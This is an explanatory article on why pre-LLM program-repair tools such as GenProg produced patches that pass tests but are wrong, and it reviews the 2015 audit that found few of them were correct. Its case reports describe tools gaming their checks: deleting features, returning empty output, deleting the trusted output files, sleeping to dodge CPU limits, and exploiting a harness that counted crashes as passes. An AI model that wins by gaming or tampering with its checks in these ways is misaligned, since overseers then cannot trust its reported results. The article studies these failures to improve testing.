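# Plausible but incorrect patches in automated program repair before language models

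## How test-driven repair works, and when a patch counts as plausible or correct

In automated program repair, a tool tries to fix a software defect without a human writing the fix. The tool takes the defective program and some statement of what the program should do, and returns a patch, which is a change to the code meant to remove the defect. Weimer, Fry and Forrest (2013), in *Leveraging Program Equivalence for Adaptive Program Repair*, date the growth of the field to 2009, when two systems, ClearView and GenProg, first worked on real-world defects. Few real programs come with a formal specification, so GenProg and many of its successors relied on tests instead. The tool produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and accepts one that passes. Weimer and colleagues called this generate-and-validate repair.

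Tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive, so a candidate patch can pass all of them and still be wrong. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, summarized the first studies of how often this happened, which found that most patches accepted by many tools of the time failed to give correct results on inputs outside the tests. The same concern now applies to patches for security vulnerabilities, where much of the evidence for a patch is that an input that used to crash the program no longer does.

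### Tests, oracles and crashes

A test suite is a set of inputs, each with a check on what the program does with it. The oracle is whatever decides whether the program's behaviour on an input is acceptable. It may be a stored copy of the expected output, a person reading the screen, or a rule as crude as "the program exited normally". In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the difficulty of telling desired from incorrect behaviour on a given input, which a human has to do when there is no automatic oracle.

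Security work often relies on an oracle that takes particularly little effort to check, which is whether the program crashes. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find the ones that crash it. Some memory errors do damage without causing a crash, so people who fuzz usually build the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program and prints a report when it makes an error such as an out-of-bounds memory access. An input that makes the unpatched program crash or trigger a sanitizer report is called a crash reproducer. It is also called a proof of vulnerability, the term used in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) notes that such an input also gives the patching system a test case.

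The definition of a crash is partly a convention. The verification server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) counts a run as a crash if any of three sanitizers produces a report, the program aborts, or the operating system stops it for touching memory it may not use (a segmentation fault). It does not count a run that only times out, gets killed or leaks memory.

### GenProg step by step

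GenProg came from the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the original algorithm. The algorithm takes a C program, at least one failing ("negative") test that exposes the defect, and some passing ("positive") tests for behaviour the patch must not break. In the journal paper's experiments, each program had one negative test and typically two to six positive ones.

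Le Goues and colleagues use nullhttpd, a small web server, as their running example. A client that sends a POST request with a negative content length can make the server write past the end of a heap buffer. The negative test sends such a request and then checks whether the server is still running. A server whose request handler does nothing would pass this test because it never crashes, even though it never serves a page. They print this variant as a warning, and to rule it out they add a positive test that fetches `index.html` and compares the result with the expected text. The risk of such patches was therefore known early on, but it was unclear how many positive tests were needed to prevent them.

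GenProg first localizes the fault by recording which statements each test executes. A statement that the failing run never reaches gets weight 0, and the tool never modifies it. A statement that only the failing run reaches gets weight 1.0. A statement that both passing and failing runs reach gets weight 0.01 in one of the two standard settings and 0 in the other. In the simplified nullhttpd code, the passing test fetches a page and executes lines 1 to 12 and 18, while the failing test, an attack, executes lines 1 to 11 and 13 to 18. The search therefore concentrates on lines 13 to 17, which handle only POST requests. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013), a later paper by GenProg's developers, reports that on their largest set of defects, uniform weights or weights favouring statements that both kinds of test execute did better than this scheme.

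GenProg changes whole statements and leaves the expressions inside them alone. The journal version deletes a statement, inserts another after it, or swaps two statements, each with equal probability. Every inserted statement is a copy of one already in the program. This assumes that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it in another, which Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus call a critical assumption of the technique in *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?* (2014). The assumption holds for nullhttpd, because another function in the server tests the content length, and GenProg can copy that test into the POST code.

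*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) dropped the swap edit, which had been up to ten times less successful than the other edits, and added a "replace" edit, which deletes a statement and inserts another in the same spot. It also limited the copied statements to ones that at least one test executes and whose variables exist at the destination. Under this rule, fewer than 10 percent of variants failed to compile, down from 32 percent.

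**Fitness.** Each variant $V$ of the program gets a score, a weighted count of the tests it passes:

$$\text{fitness}(V) = W_{pos}\cdot\#\{\text{positive tests } V \text{ passes}\} + W_{neg}\cdot\#\{\text{negative tests } V \text{ passes}\}$$

The journal paper sets $W_{pos}=1$ and $W_{neg}=10$. With five positive tests and one negative test, the unpatched program scores 5 and a variant that passes everything scores 15. A variant that stops the failure but breaks two of the five positive tests scores 13, well above the program it came from, so the search will tend to keep it and build on it. Variants that do not compile score 0. (The conference version weights negative tests only twice as heavily. To save time it scores most variants on a random tenth of the test suite, and runs all the tests only on the best.)

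**Selection and crossover.** GenProg keeps a population of 40 variants. In each generation, it discards those with fitness 0 and picks parents from the rest, favouring those with higher fitness. For each pair of parents, it cuts both lists of statements at a random point and swaps everything after the cut, which can combine two partial fixes in one program. It then makes further random edits before starting the next generation.

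GenProg stops searching when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. A successful variant usually contains at least ten times more changes than it needs. GenProg removes the extra changes by delta debugging, which systematically drops changes until removing any one of the rest would make a test fail. The final patches in the journal paper average 5.1 lines. Because minimization also relies only on the tests, it can remove an edit that protects behaviour no test exercises.

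### The 2012 result: 55 of 105 defects

In the conference paper that made GenProg famous, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues searched the version histories of open-source C programs for revisions that passed tests the previous revision had failed. Each pair of revisions gave them a defect that developers had cared enough to fix, and the tests that the earlier revision failed served as the negative tests. They collected 105 defects from eight programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. For each defect, they ran ten GenProg searches in parallel for up to twelve hours.

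| Program | What it does | Tests | Defects | GenProg found a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fbc | BASIC compiler | 773 | 3 | 1 |
| gmp | high-precision arithmetic | 146 | 2 | 1 |
| gzip | data compression | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| libtiff | image processing | 78 | 24 | 17 |
| lighttpd | web server | 295 | 9 | 5 |
| php | web programming language | 8,471 | 44 | 28 |
| python | programming language | 355 | 11 | 1 |
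| wireshark | network packet analysis | 63 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10,193** | **105** | **55** |

All 105 attempts together cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 for each of the 55 successes, which the paper's title rounds up to $8. A successful search took 96 minutes on average. The tests and repairs were spread unevenly across the programs. About five in six tests belong to php, while gzip has twelve, and php and libtiff together account for 45 of the 55 repairs.

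"Repaired" here meant that the test scripts reported the patched program as passing its tests. When Le Goues and colleagues let every search run to the end, they collected 318 distinct patches. They compared the patches for two defects with the human fixes and left a study of patch quality to future work. An audit three years later found that very few of the reported patches were correct.

### RSRepair and AE

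Two later tools kept GenProg's style of edit but changed how they search for candidates. One of them, RSRepair, replaces evolution with random single edits. It first runs the tests most likely to expose a bad patch, and abandons a candidate at its first failed test. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) explains that the tool appeared under two names. Qi, Mao and Lei (2013) introduced it as TrpAutoRepair in *Efficient Automated Program Repair through Fault-Recorded Testing Prioritization*, and Qi, Mao and colleagues (2014) called it RSRepair in a paper on the strength of random search. In the 2014 comparison, it needed fewer candidates and fewer test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 defects.

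The test suites help explain why random search beats evolutionary search. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) observe in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that most of the 105 defects have a single negative test. For these defects, the unpatched program already passes every other test, so the score can improve only when a patch passes the negative test, and there are no intermediate improvements to guide the search. Giving the negative test more weight makes that one improvement larger but doesn't create intermediate ones.

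AE, the tool that Weimer and colleagues presented in 2013, uses no randomness. They had grouped more than 500,000 of GenProg's variants by test output and found that, on average, 99 percent of the variants for a given defect gave the same results on every test as some other variant. AE tries to skip such duplicates before testing them. It treats two candidates as equivalent if their text is identical or if they differ only by code that has no effect or in the order of statements that do not interact. It considers single edits in a fixed order and first runs the test that has failed most often so far. Skipping equivalents cut the number of possible single edits across the benchmark from about 7.9 million to 0.92 million. AE found patches for 53 of the 105 defects. On the 45 that GenProg had also patched, AE cost $4.40 in computing time, compared with $14.78 for GenProg.

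GenProg, RSRepair and AE all stop at the first candidate patch that passes the tests. A faster search finds that patch sooner but does not change how it behaves on untested inputs.

### Plausible and correct

Let $I$ be the set of all inputs the program can receive, and for each input $x$ let $A(x)$ be the set of behaviours that count as acceptable. Write $P'(x)$ for what the patched program does on $x$. A test is a pair $(x, c)$, where $c$ is a check that the program's behaviour either passes or fails, and the test suite $T$ is a finite set of such pairs. Then:

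- the patch is **plausible** if $P'(x)$ passes $c$ for every $(x,c)\in T$;
- the patch is **correct** if $P'(x)\in A(x)$ for every $x\in I$.

The first definition is essentially that of Long and Rinard, who call a patch plausible if it passes all the test cases used to validate it. Qi, Long and colleagues require slightly more: the patched program must produce correct output for every input in the test suite. The two definitions differ only when a test checks something less than the output, such as an exit code of 0, which Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy.

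A plausible patch is not necessarily correct. Since $T$ is finite and a program's possible inputs are for practical purposes endless, there is always some input $x^*$ that no test uses. If a correctly patched program is changed to do something unacceptable on $x^*$ and is otherwise the same, it still passes every test but is no longer correct. A program can also misbehave on an input $x$ that the tests do use and still pass, if $c$ accepts some behaviour outside $A(x)$. Every correct patch is plausible, however, provided no check rejects acceptable behaviour.

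Le Goues, Pradel and Roychoudhury (2019), in *Automated Program Repair*, give an extreme example of a plausible but incorrect patch. Their example program classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, and one "repair" lists the tested triangles with the expected answer for each. It passes all the tests but is useless for any other triangle. A plausible patch that fits the tests but not the intended behaviour is called an overfitting patch, a term borrowed from machine learning. Smith and colleagues measured overfitting as it is measured in machine learning, by judging patches on held-out tests that the repair tool never saw.

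In 2013, AE's developers formally defined a good repair as one that passes every future test the original program would have passed and also prevents future instances of the same defect. A repair tool can check neither condition, because both concern tests that do not exist yet.

Terminology varies between papers. In GenProg's papers, a "repair" is any patch that makes the program pass all the tests. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which works with vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge, counts a patch as "correct" if the known crashing input no longer crashes the program and the project's functional tests pass. Both terms describe a plausible patch as defined above.

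### A toy example: a comment and a 16-byte buffer

The following C function copies a record's comment into a 16-byte buffer. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so the buffer has room for 15 characters.

```c
/* Returns 0 if it accepts the record, -1 if it rejects it. */
int load_comment(const struct record *r, char out[16])
{
    out[0] = '\0';
    if (r->comment != NULL)
        strcpy(out, r->comment);    /* copies without checking length */
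    return 0;
}
```

The function should keep comments of up to 15 characters and reject records with longer ones. The test suite has four tests. Three use records without a comment and check that the function returns 0 and leaves the buffer empty. The fourth supplies a 40-byte comment and checks only that nothing crashes. The original function fails the fourth test under a sanitizer because `strcpy` writes 41 bytes, the last 25 of them past the end of the buffer.

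One patch adds a bounds check in front of the copy:

```c
    if (r->comment != NULL) {
        if (strlen(r->comment) > 15)
            return -1;
        strcpy(out, r->comment);
    }
```

Another patch deletes the `strcpy` line.

| Comment in the record | Tested? | Intended | With the bounds check | With the copy deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes, three tests | accept, empty buffer | accept, empty buffer | accept, empty buffer |
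| 5 characters | no | accept and keep | accept and keep | accept, comment lost |
| 15 characters | no | accept and keep | accept and keep | accept, comment lost |
| 16 characters | no | reject | reject | accept, comment lost |
| 40 characters | yes, for a crash only | reject | reject | accept, comment lost |

Both patches pass all four tests, so both are plausible, but only the bounds check is correct. The deletion mishandles short comments, which none of the tests include. It also mishandles the 40-character comment in the fourth test, where the function should reject the record but instead accepts it with an empty comment. The patch still passes that test because the test only checks whether the function crashes.

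GenProg's score cannot separate the two patches either. With the journal paper's weights, the original function scores 3 and both patched versions score 13. Fault localization even steers the search toward the deletion. The copy has weight 1.0 because only the failing run reaches it, while the two statements before it have weight 0.01 each. The final `return` has weight 0 because the sanitizer stops the failing run before it gets there.

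Suppose this function were the whole program and GenProg used the edits of its 2012 conference version. Nine single edits are possible at the copy: delete it, insert one of the function's four statements before it, or replace it with one of the four. Four of the nine pass every test: deleting the copy, inserting `return 0;` before it, and replacing it with `return 0;` or with `out[0] = '\0';`. GenProg chooses among deleting, inserting and replacing with equal probability, so a random edit at the copy passes with probability 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/6, or 7/12. All four passing edits lose every comment. GenProg cannot produce the correct patch, because no statement in the function compares a length with anything. A larger program might contain a suitable length check to copy, as nullhttpd did, but it would also contain many more harmless statements that could replace the copy.

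A fifth test, which requires a five-character comment to come back unchanged, would rule out all four of these edits, but not a bounds check with the wrong limit. A patch that rejects comments of more than 30 characters passes all five tests, yet a comment of 16 to 30 characters still overflows the buffer.

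## Case reports from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers described some of its worst patches two years before the 2015 audit. The fullest collection is in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Westley Weimer's 2013 keynote at a symposium on search-based software engineering. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) retells three of his cases in more detail. Weimer and Stephanie Forrest, another GenProg developer, are among its co-authors.

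### Four cases from the 2013 keynote

One of the first programs GenProg repaired was nullhttpd, a web server with an overflow in its handling of POST requests. The developers supplied five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching `index.html`, and one test that ran the exploit. None of the five sent a POST request. GenProg's patch stopped the exploit by removing the POST feature. When the developers added a sixth test of ordinary behaviour, which sent a POST request, GenProg found a repair that kept the feature.

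In the 2012 journal paper, Le Goues and colleagues explain that deleting the POST code was the quickest way to pass every test, since only the exploit ran it. Once the sixth test was added, any patch that removed POST support failed, and fault localization made the search less likely to change the POST statements that the new test executed. The resulting repair is five lines long and sends POST data through the function that already checked the length. The server's maintainers instead added a bounds check to the function that overflowed.

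Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program. Their tests checked that the output was in sorted order, but not that it contained the same elements as the input, which a correct sort also requires. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no elements out of order.

In another project, the developers were repairing assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. Each test compared the program's output file with a file that held the trusted output. GenProg produced a program that deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues add that after several generations, many clearly broken variants suddenly received perfect scores. One variant had deleted the trusted files, and the test script gave full marks when they were missing, so all the other variants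 passed too. Comparing the whole output with a trusted copy is normally a strict check, but here the program under test could delete the copy.

Little has been published about this case. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010), but that paper does not describe the deleted files. Schulte and colleagues did run variants in a virtual machine, because a randomly changed assembly program might execute anything. They also warn that a patch could damage behaviour that no test checks, but say this had not been a problem in practice.

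The last of the four cases concerns infinite loops, which are common in randomly edited programs. The developers limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches that limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped it. Weimer also lists programs that killed the shell that had started them, and programs that sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose servers they were renting, warned them about spam.

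Weimer also mentions a php test harness that counted crashing programs as passing, and some strange tests in large open-source projects. One passed only if the date was before December 31, 2012. Another generated a random identifier beginning with 999 and then, because of a typo, checked that it began with 9996.

Each case shows that a particular failure can happen and which gap in the tests allowed it. This is useful to anyone writing tests, but it does not show how often the failure occurs. Weimer chose his examples to argue for better tests, and Lehman and colleagues selected theirs from 90 submissions for a collection of surprising results, so neither would have included an ordinary correct patch. Estimating a rate requires choosing a set of defects in advance and judging every patch the tool produces for them.

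### Weimer's rule and three questions

Weimer drew a general rule from these experiences:

$$\text{repair quality} = \min(\text{technique},\ \text{test suite})$$

The two quantities have no units, and nobody measured them. Under the rule, the weaker of the two limits the result. In the sorting case, a better search algorithm would still have found the empty list, only sooner. Weimer observed that repair researchers trusted whoever supplied the tests, and he urged them to measure the quality of their test suites or generate better ones.

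Taken literally, the rule is too strong, because a tool can produce a correct patch, such as the bounds check in the toy example, even when the tests are weak. A tool that relies on the tests alone will do this only by luck. A tool with some other basis for ranking bounds checks above deletions could do better.

Weimer also proposed three questions to ask about any test:

- Can the empty program pass it?
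- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

He gave two examples of weak tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including an empty program and one that crashes immediately. The other passes any program whose output doesn't contain a known bad string. This includes any program that prints nothing, even one that loops forever, if the harness stops it and then checks the output. The sorting tests are also weak, because they only check that the output is in order and so pass a program that prints nothing.

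These questions identify only very weak tests. The page-fetching tests for nullhttpd do well on all three, because an empty program, an infinite loop and a program that always crashes would all fail to return the contents of `index.html`. But GenProg was still able to remove POST, because those tests check only page fetching.

### openldap: deleting support for tags the server did not use

The developers also published cases in which a patch removed code but, in their view, did little or no harm. Two of these appear in the 2012 journal paper and again in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a 2025 retrospective by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues.

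One case concerns openldap, a server for directories such as a company's internal phone list. Each element of a request has a numeric tag that identifies its type. Tags up to 127 fit in one byte, and larger tags continue into further bytes. A loop in the server read and checked those extra bytes. An attacker could send a malformed request that made an assertion fail and crashed the server, without logging in.

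Le Goues and colleagues used the first 25 seconds of openldap's regression suite as the positive tests. They made the negative test by copying a positive test and inserting the attack in the middle. GenProg's patch deleted the loop, so the patched server handles only tags up to 127. A more natural repair would have corrected the check and kept support for larger tags. But openldap defines only about 30 tags, and Le Goues and colleagues conclude in the retrospective that GenProg's patch and the human fix behave identically in practice.

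This is a good argument, but it depends on knowing how many tags the openldap server defined. The developers knew this, while GenProg could check only whether the tests passed. If openldap had used tags above 127 and the tests had left them out, GenProg could have produced the same patch, which would have been incorrect.

### php: disabling a function on a working web server

GenProg's patch for php removed a feature that programs used. Version 5.2.1 of the php interpreter miscalculated the length of the result when a program replaced a single character with a very long string, and an attacker could exploit the error to run code. The patch disabled single-character replacement, so a call to `str_replace` that searched for one character returned the original string unchanged. Calls that searched for longer strings worked as before. The three positive tests covered basic features such as iteration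 and splitting strings.

To measure the damage, Le Goues and colleagues replayed the 12,375 requests that the room reservation system of the University of Virginia's computer science department received on November 11, 2008. The system has 16,417 lines of PHP code and calls `str_replace` in 28 places. A request counted as successful only if the server returned the correct data, bit for bit, before the client made its next request.

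Le Goues and colleagues report in the retrospective that pausing the server to search for a repair would have delayed 2 percent of requests. Once the patch was in place, the share of PHP requests whose responses differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They give the traffic as 130,000 HTTP requests and 12,000 PHP requests. But according to the 2012 paper, the larger set (138,226 requests over 14 hours) was used to test repairs to two other programs, nullhttpd and lighttpd, so the evidence on the php patch comes from the smaller set.

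The calls to `str_replace` help explain why so little changed. Eleven of the 28 calls replaced strings of several characters, and the patch did not affect those. Many of the others were in code that rarely ran. Some replaced a character that might not be there, such as an underscore in a form label, and when it was absent the result was still correct. A few helped protect the database from SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a user's input. The patch disabled those too, but the system also called a separate function for the same purpose, so it remained protected.

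The replay is good evidence that users of this reservation system would hardly have noticed the patch. It provides little evidence about other PHP applications, some of which might replace single characters on every page. The traffic is in effect a much larger test suite, but it covers only the features that people used that day.

Fuzzing also did not reveal the function that the php patch had disabled. Le Goues and colleagues sent 100,000 automatically generated requests to each of the three patched programs, and none failed more of them than it had before its patch. They also tried ten new variants of each exploit. The original lighttpd was vulnerable to nine of its ten, and the patched version resisted them all, so the patches did more than recognize one particular attack. The lighttpd patch left a variable uninitialized, however, and they acknowledge that it might reduce functionality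 on very long messages, depending on the machine.

GenProg's developers also picked the favourable cases, so these have the same limitation as Weimer's failures. In the retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues say they selected bugs they considered illustrative, and they concede that this is more subjective than comparing every patch with the human fix. They defend the approach by arguing that a defect can have many good fixes, so a strict comparison with one human patch is probably too demanding. The openldap patch supports that point, as it looks quite different from the human fix. These cases show that some deletions are harmless, but they don't show how common harmless deletions are.

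### When the developers would accept a deletion

In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues argued that disabling a feature is often a legitimate response to an attack. Administrators already do something similar when they switch a system to a "safe mode" or make it read-only. Le Goues and colleagues considered the nullhttpd patch that removed POST a reasonable quick fix, and safer than running the server read-only. The retrospective makes the narrower claim that deleting functionality may be acceptable when the vulnerability is particularly severe and no human operator is available. Many vulnerabilities are in code that rarely runs, so removing that code may affect users very little.

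The argument makes most sense for the system GenProg's developers had in mind, which would repair a server without human help. An intrusion detector watches incoming requests. When one looks suspicious, the system pauses the server and gives the request to GenProg as a negative test. If GenProg finds a patch, the system can install it immediately. With no developer available, the alternatives are to keep the server offline, block suspicious requests or leave the server open to attack. A patch that removes a minor feature may well be better than any of these. Once a developer can write a proper fix, the case for removing the feature is much weaker.

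Even without an operator, other conditions have to hold. The users of that particular server must be able to do without the feature, which someone can estimate from its traffic, as the developers did for the reservation system. The tests must protect the features that users do need. For security vulnerabilities, Le Goues and colleagues also wanted "a strong final check of patch validity before deployment". They suggested GenProg as a temporary remedy for bugs that would otherwise take days to patch, so someone must later learn that the feature is missing and restore it.

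Le Goues and colleagues also tested what a false alarm might do. They ran GenProg to "repair" nullhttpd against three legitimate requests that the detector had scored as nearly suspicious. GenProg found no patch for one request, because no variant could treat it differently from an almost identical request in the tests. The patches for the other two changed details of the server's replies, and one of them removed an instruction telling browsers not to store the page. Neither patch caused a significant loss of requests.

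The defence also assumes that a bad patch will usually remove a feature rather than create a new vulnerability. Le Goues and colleagues say in their 2013 article on open problems in software repair that this matches their experience with GenProg, but they call the observation anecdotal and give no count. A patch can also do both. The php patch would have exposed the reservation system's database to SQL injection if the system had relied on `str_replace` alone to protect it.

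## The 2015 audit of GenProg, RSRepair and AE patches

GenProg's developers had posted the patches from the 2012 experiment, along with the buggy programs, the tests and a virtual machine to run them on. The developers of RSRepair and AE had posted their patches too. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard, all at MIT, used this material to check whether the patches were correct, and presented the results in July 2015 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing. Several papers had already analysed these patches, but Qi and colleagues found none that had systematically checked whether they were correct. They also wanted to include a fourth tool, PAR, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests.

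The auditors first applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test suite's inputs and compared its output with the correct output. This should have been redundant, because each tool was supposed to accept only patches that passed the tests. They then read every patch that passed this check, along with the surrounding code, to decide whether it removed the defect. For each one they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that exposes the error.

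GenProg's archive held 414 patches from ten runs on each defect. The 2012 paper counts only distinct patches, which is presumably why its figure is lower, at 318. AE's archive held one patch for each of 54 defects, while AE's paper lists 53 defects. RSRepair's developers had run their tool 100 times on each of 24 defects, and Qi and colleagues took the first five patches for each defect, 120 in all.

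| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Correct, as a share of plausible | 4.5% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Defects with a reported patch | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 588 patches, 181 were plausible in the auditors' stricter sense, which requires correct output on every test input. Twelve of those 181, or 6.6 percent, were correct.

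Percentages of patches can mislead because a defect that GenProg patched in all ten runs counts ten times as much as one it patched once. The three tools also worked on the same benchmark and often found equivalent patches. Counting defects avoids both problems. Twenty-eight defects had a plausible patch from at least one tool, and three of them, or about 11 percent, had a correct one.

### The correct patches

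Qi and colleagues explain each correct patch in a longer version of the audit, which Qi submitted as his master's thesis. All three tools repaired the same python defect by removing an `if` statement that handled two-digit years. Python's developers had removed the same statement because they had decided to drop the feature, not because it was faulty. All three tools also repaired a php defect by removing a check that had become obsolete.

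Only AE repaired the third defect, which could make php's URL-parsing function misread a URL that contained a question mark. AE copied an existing `if` statement to a second place in the function, where it has the same effect as the code php's developers added. This is the only one of the 12 correct patches that adds code. The other 11 delete an `if` statement, which was the right change for the other two defects. Most of the plausible but incorrect patches were also deletions.

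### How wrong patches passed the tests

Most of the patches that gave wrong output on the tools' own tests came from two programs. The next table shows, for each tool, how many defects had a reported patch and how many had a plausible one.

| Program | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| libtiff | 17, then 3 | 15, then 1 | 17, then 5 |
| php | 28, then 5 | 1, then 1 | 22, then 7 |
| the other six programs | 10, then 10 | 8, then 8 | 15, then 15 |

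Of the eight programs, only libtiff and php had defects whose reported patches all turned out to be implausible. The first stage of the audit therefore mainly exposed faults in how these two programs were tested. In both, the tests relied on a weak proxy for correct behavior.

The libtiff tests run small command-line tools that process image files. Of the 78 test scripts, 73 check only that the tool finishes with exit code 0, the usual signal for success. A tool that writes the wrong image, or no image, passes these 73 tests if it exits normally. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 gave wrong output on at least one test input. Qi and colleagues understood from Claire Le Goues, GenProg's lead author, that libtiff's own developers had written the test scripts.

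The fault in php's tests was more complicated, and it arose where GenProg's code met php's. Php's developers check their interpreter with a test script that is itself written in php. GenProg's harness, a C program that reported results back to the search, ran this script on the patched interpreter. The patch could therefore change the behaviour of the script that was supposed to judge it. The harness then decided the result with two lines of C:

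```c
int res = system(buffer) >> 8;
if (res == 0) { /* accept patch */
```

Here `buffer` holds the command that runs the test script. On Linux, the lowest eight bits of the number that `system` returns record whether a signal killed the process, and the next eight bits hold the exit code. The shift by eight throws the signal away. A segmentation fault is signal 11, so a crash looks the same as a success:

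| What the patched php does with the test script | `system` returns | After the shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs it, and the test passes | 0 | 0 | accept |
| runs it, the test fails, and the script exits with code 1 | 256 | 1 | reject |
| exits with code 0 although the test failed | 0 | 0 | accept |
| crashes with a segmentation fault | 11 | 0 | accept |

In their conference talk, Qi and colleagues showed an accepted php patch that reduced the interpreter's main function to `exit(0)`. The patched interpreter could not run any php program, including the test script, but it ended every test with the exit code for success. Two of Weimer's three questions were whether an empty program or one that always crashes could pass, and with this harness both could. This was probably the php harness Weimer had mentioned in his keynote. As in the assembly-code project, the program under test had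 access to part of its own oracle.

The paper gives two totals for php patches, 196 and 167, each with 29 plausible, and the thesis repeats both. The total of 196 is consistent with the overall count of 304 implausible GenProg patches, while 167 is consistent with a statement that libtiff and php together account for 322 of the 414 patches. The discrepancy does not affect the counts by defect.

RSRepair and AE inherited these problems because they used GenProg's testing setup. Only 5 of the 75 RSRepair patches for libtiff were plausible, and all five were for the same defect. GenProg found patches for 52 percent of defects in its own 2012 paper, but for only 16 of 119 Java defects, or 13 percent, in the PAR study. Qi and colleagues suggest that weak proxies may also explain this discrepancy. This is weaker evidence because GenProg works on C, so PAR's developers had to compare their tool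 with a Java reimplementation.

### Older patches with the same problem

The thesis also covers 11 defects from two GenProg papers published in 2009. Nine of the patches were incorrect, and the two correct ones fixed example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

One of the nine was for `uniq`, a Unix tool that removes repeated lines. The patched version treats every input file as empty. It passed because the tests checked only the exit code. Another was for `look`, which searches a sorted file for lines that begin with a given string. The patched version exits without printing anything. Comparing the output would not have caught this patch, because the correct output for every test was empty.

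The patch for `units`, a program that converts between units of measurement, did not fix the memory error it targeted. The original program copies what the user types into a buffer without checking the length, so a long line overflows it. The patched program clears its table of units whenever it reads a unit it does not recognize, and every conversion after that fails. Qi and colleagues note that the overflow remains and can still crash the patched program. Even if an input that crashed the original program no longer crashed the patched one, that would therefore have been poor evidence that the vulnerability was gone.

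### How firm the verdicts are

The plausible patches gave the right output on every test input, so weak proxies do not explain why so few of them were correct. Rejecting any of them required a standard other than the tests. If the audit had rejected every patch that differed from the developers' version, critics could have objected that a defect can have many good fixes.

The new tests leave little room for dispute about the rejected patches. Each rejected patch comes with an input for which the patched program gives the wrong output and the developers' corrected version gives the right one. Qi and colleagues published all the tests, so anyone who disagrees can run them, but would have to argue that the patched program's output is acceptable. That may be possible in some cases. They acknowledge that correctness can be hard to determine, or even to define, but say it was clear for all the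 defects and patches they examined.

Qi and colleagues judged a patch correct by reading the code and concluding that the patch has the same effect as the developers' change. They had only three short changes to compare, so there were few chances to make a mistake.

These results also explain why GenProg produced simple patches for defects that humans had fixed with complex ones, a question the developers of GenProg and AE had raised in their papers. According to Qi and colleagues, removing the defects required complex changes, and the simple patches did not remove them.

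### Running GenProg again with better tests

Stronger tests might have led GenProg to better patches, as they had with nullhttpd. Qi and colleagues tested this on the benchmark. They repaired the php harness, made the 73 weak libtiff scripts compare the images or their metadata with the correct ones, and added the new tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches. Then they repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch, with the same random seed.

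The original runs had produced 409 incorrect patches. The repeated runs produced 13, for one defect in libtiff and one in lighttpd, and all 13 were plausible but wrong. When Qi and colleagues added one test for each of these two defects and ran GenProg again, it found no patches. With adequate tests, the number of benchmark defects that GenProg patches falls from 55 to two.

Qi and colleagues summarize this as "Stronger Test Suites Don't Help", which is true if the aim is more correct patches. Stronger tests still help a developer who would otherwise have installed one of the 409 wrong patches, since that developer is better off with no patch. In terms of Weimer's rule, the repair technique had become the limiting factor instead of the tests.

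One possible explanation is that GenProg's search space contains no correct patches for these defects. Many fixes need an expression that appears nowhere in the program, so GenProg has nothing to copy. Qi and colleagues point to SPR, a later tool whose search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only three of those patches are also in GenProg's search space.

The other explanation is that correct patches exist in the search space but GenProg cannot find them efficiently. Most defects have only one failing test, so the fitness score provides no gradient for the search to follow, and adding tests that the original program already passes does not create one.

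Both explanations may hold, but the first probably accounts for more of the failures. GenProg found correct patches for two defects, and the three correct patches known to be in its search space are probably for the same three defects that AE repaired. This would leave one clear failure of search, the php defect in URL parsing. AE repaired it by copying a statement, which GenProg can also do, but GenProg found no patch. For many other defects, nobody has found a correct patch in GenProg's search space, but one could still exist because GenProg can combine several edits and nobody could check all the combinations.

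### Limits of the audit

All the main results come from one benchmark of eight C programs. GenProg's developers assembled it, so Qi and colleagues cannot have picked defects to make GenProg look bad. But the results depend heavily on the tests that came with those programs. Qi and colleagues expect that patches that delete code would pass less often if the tests covered more of the code around each defect.

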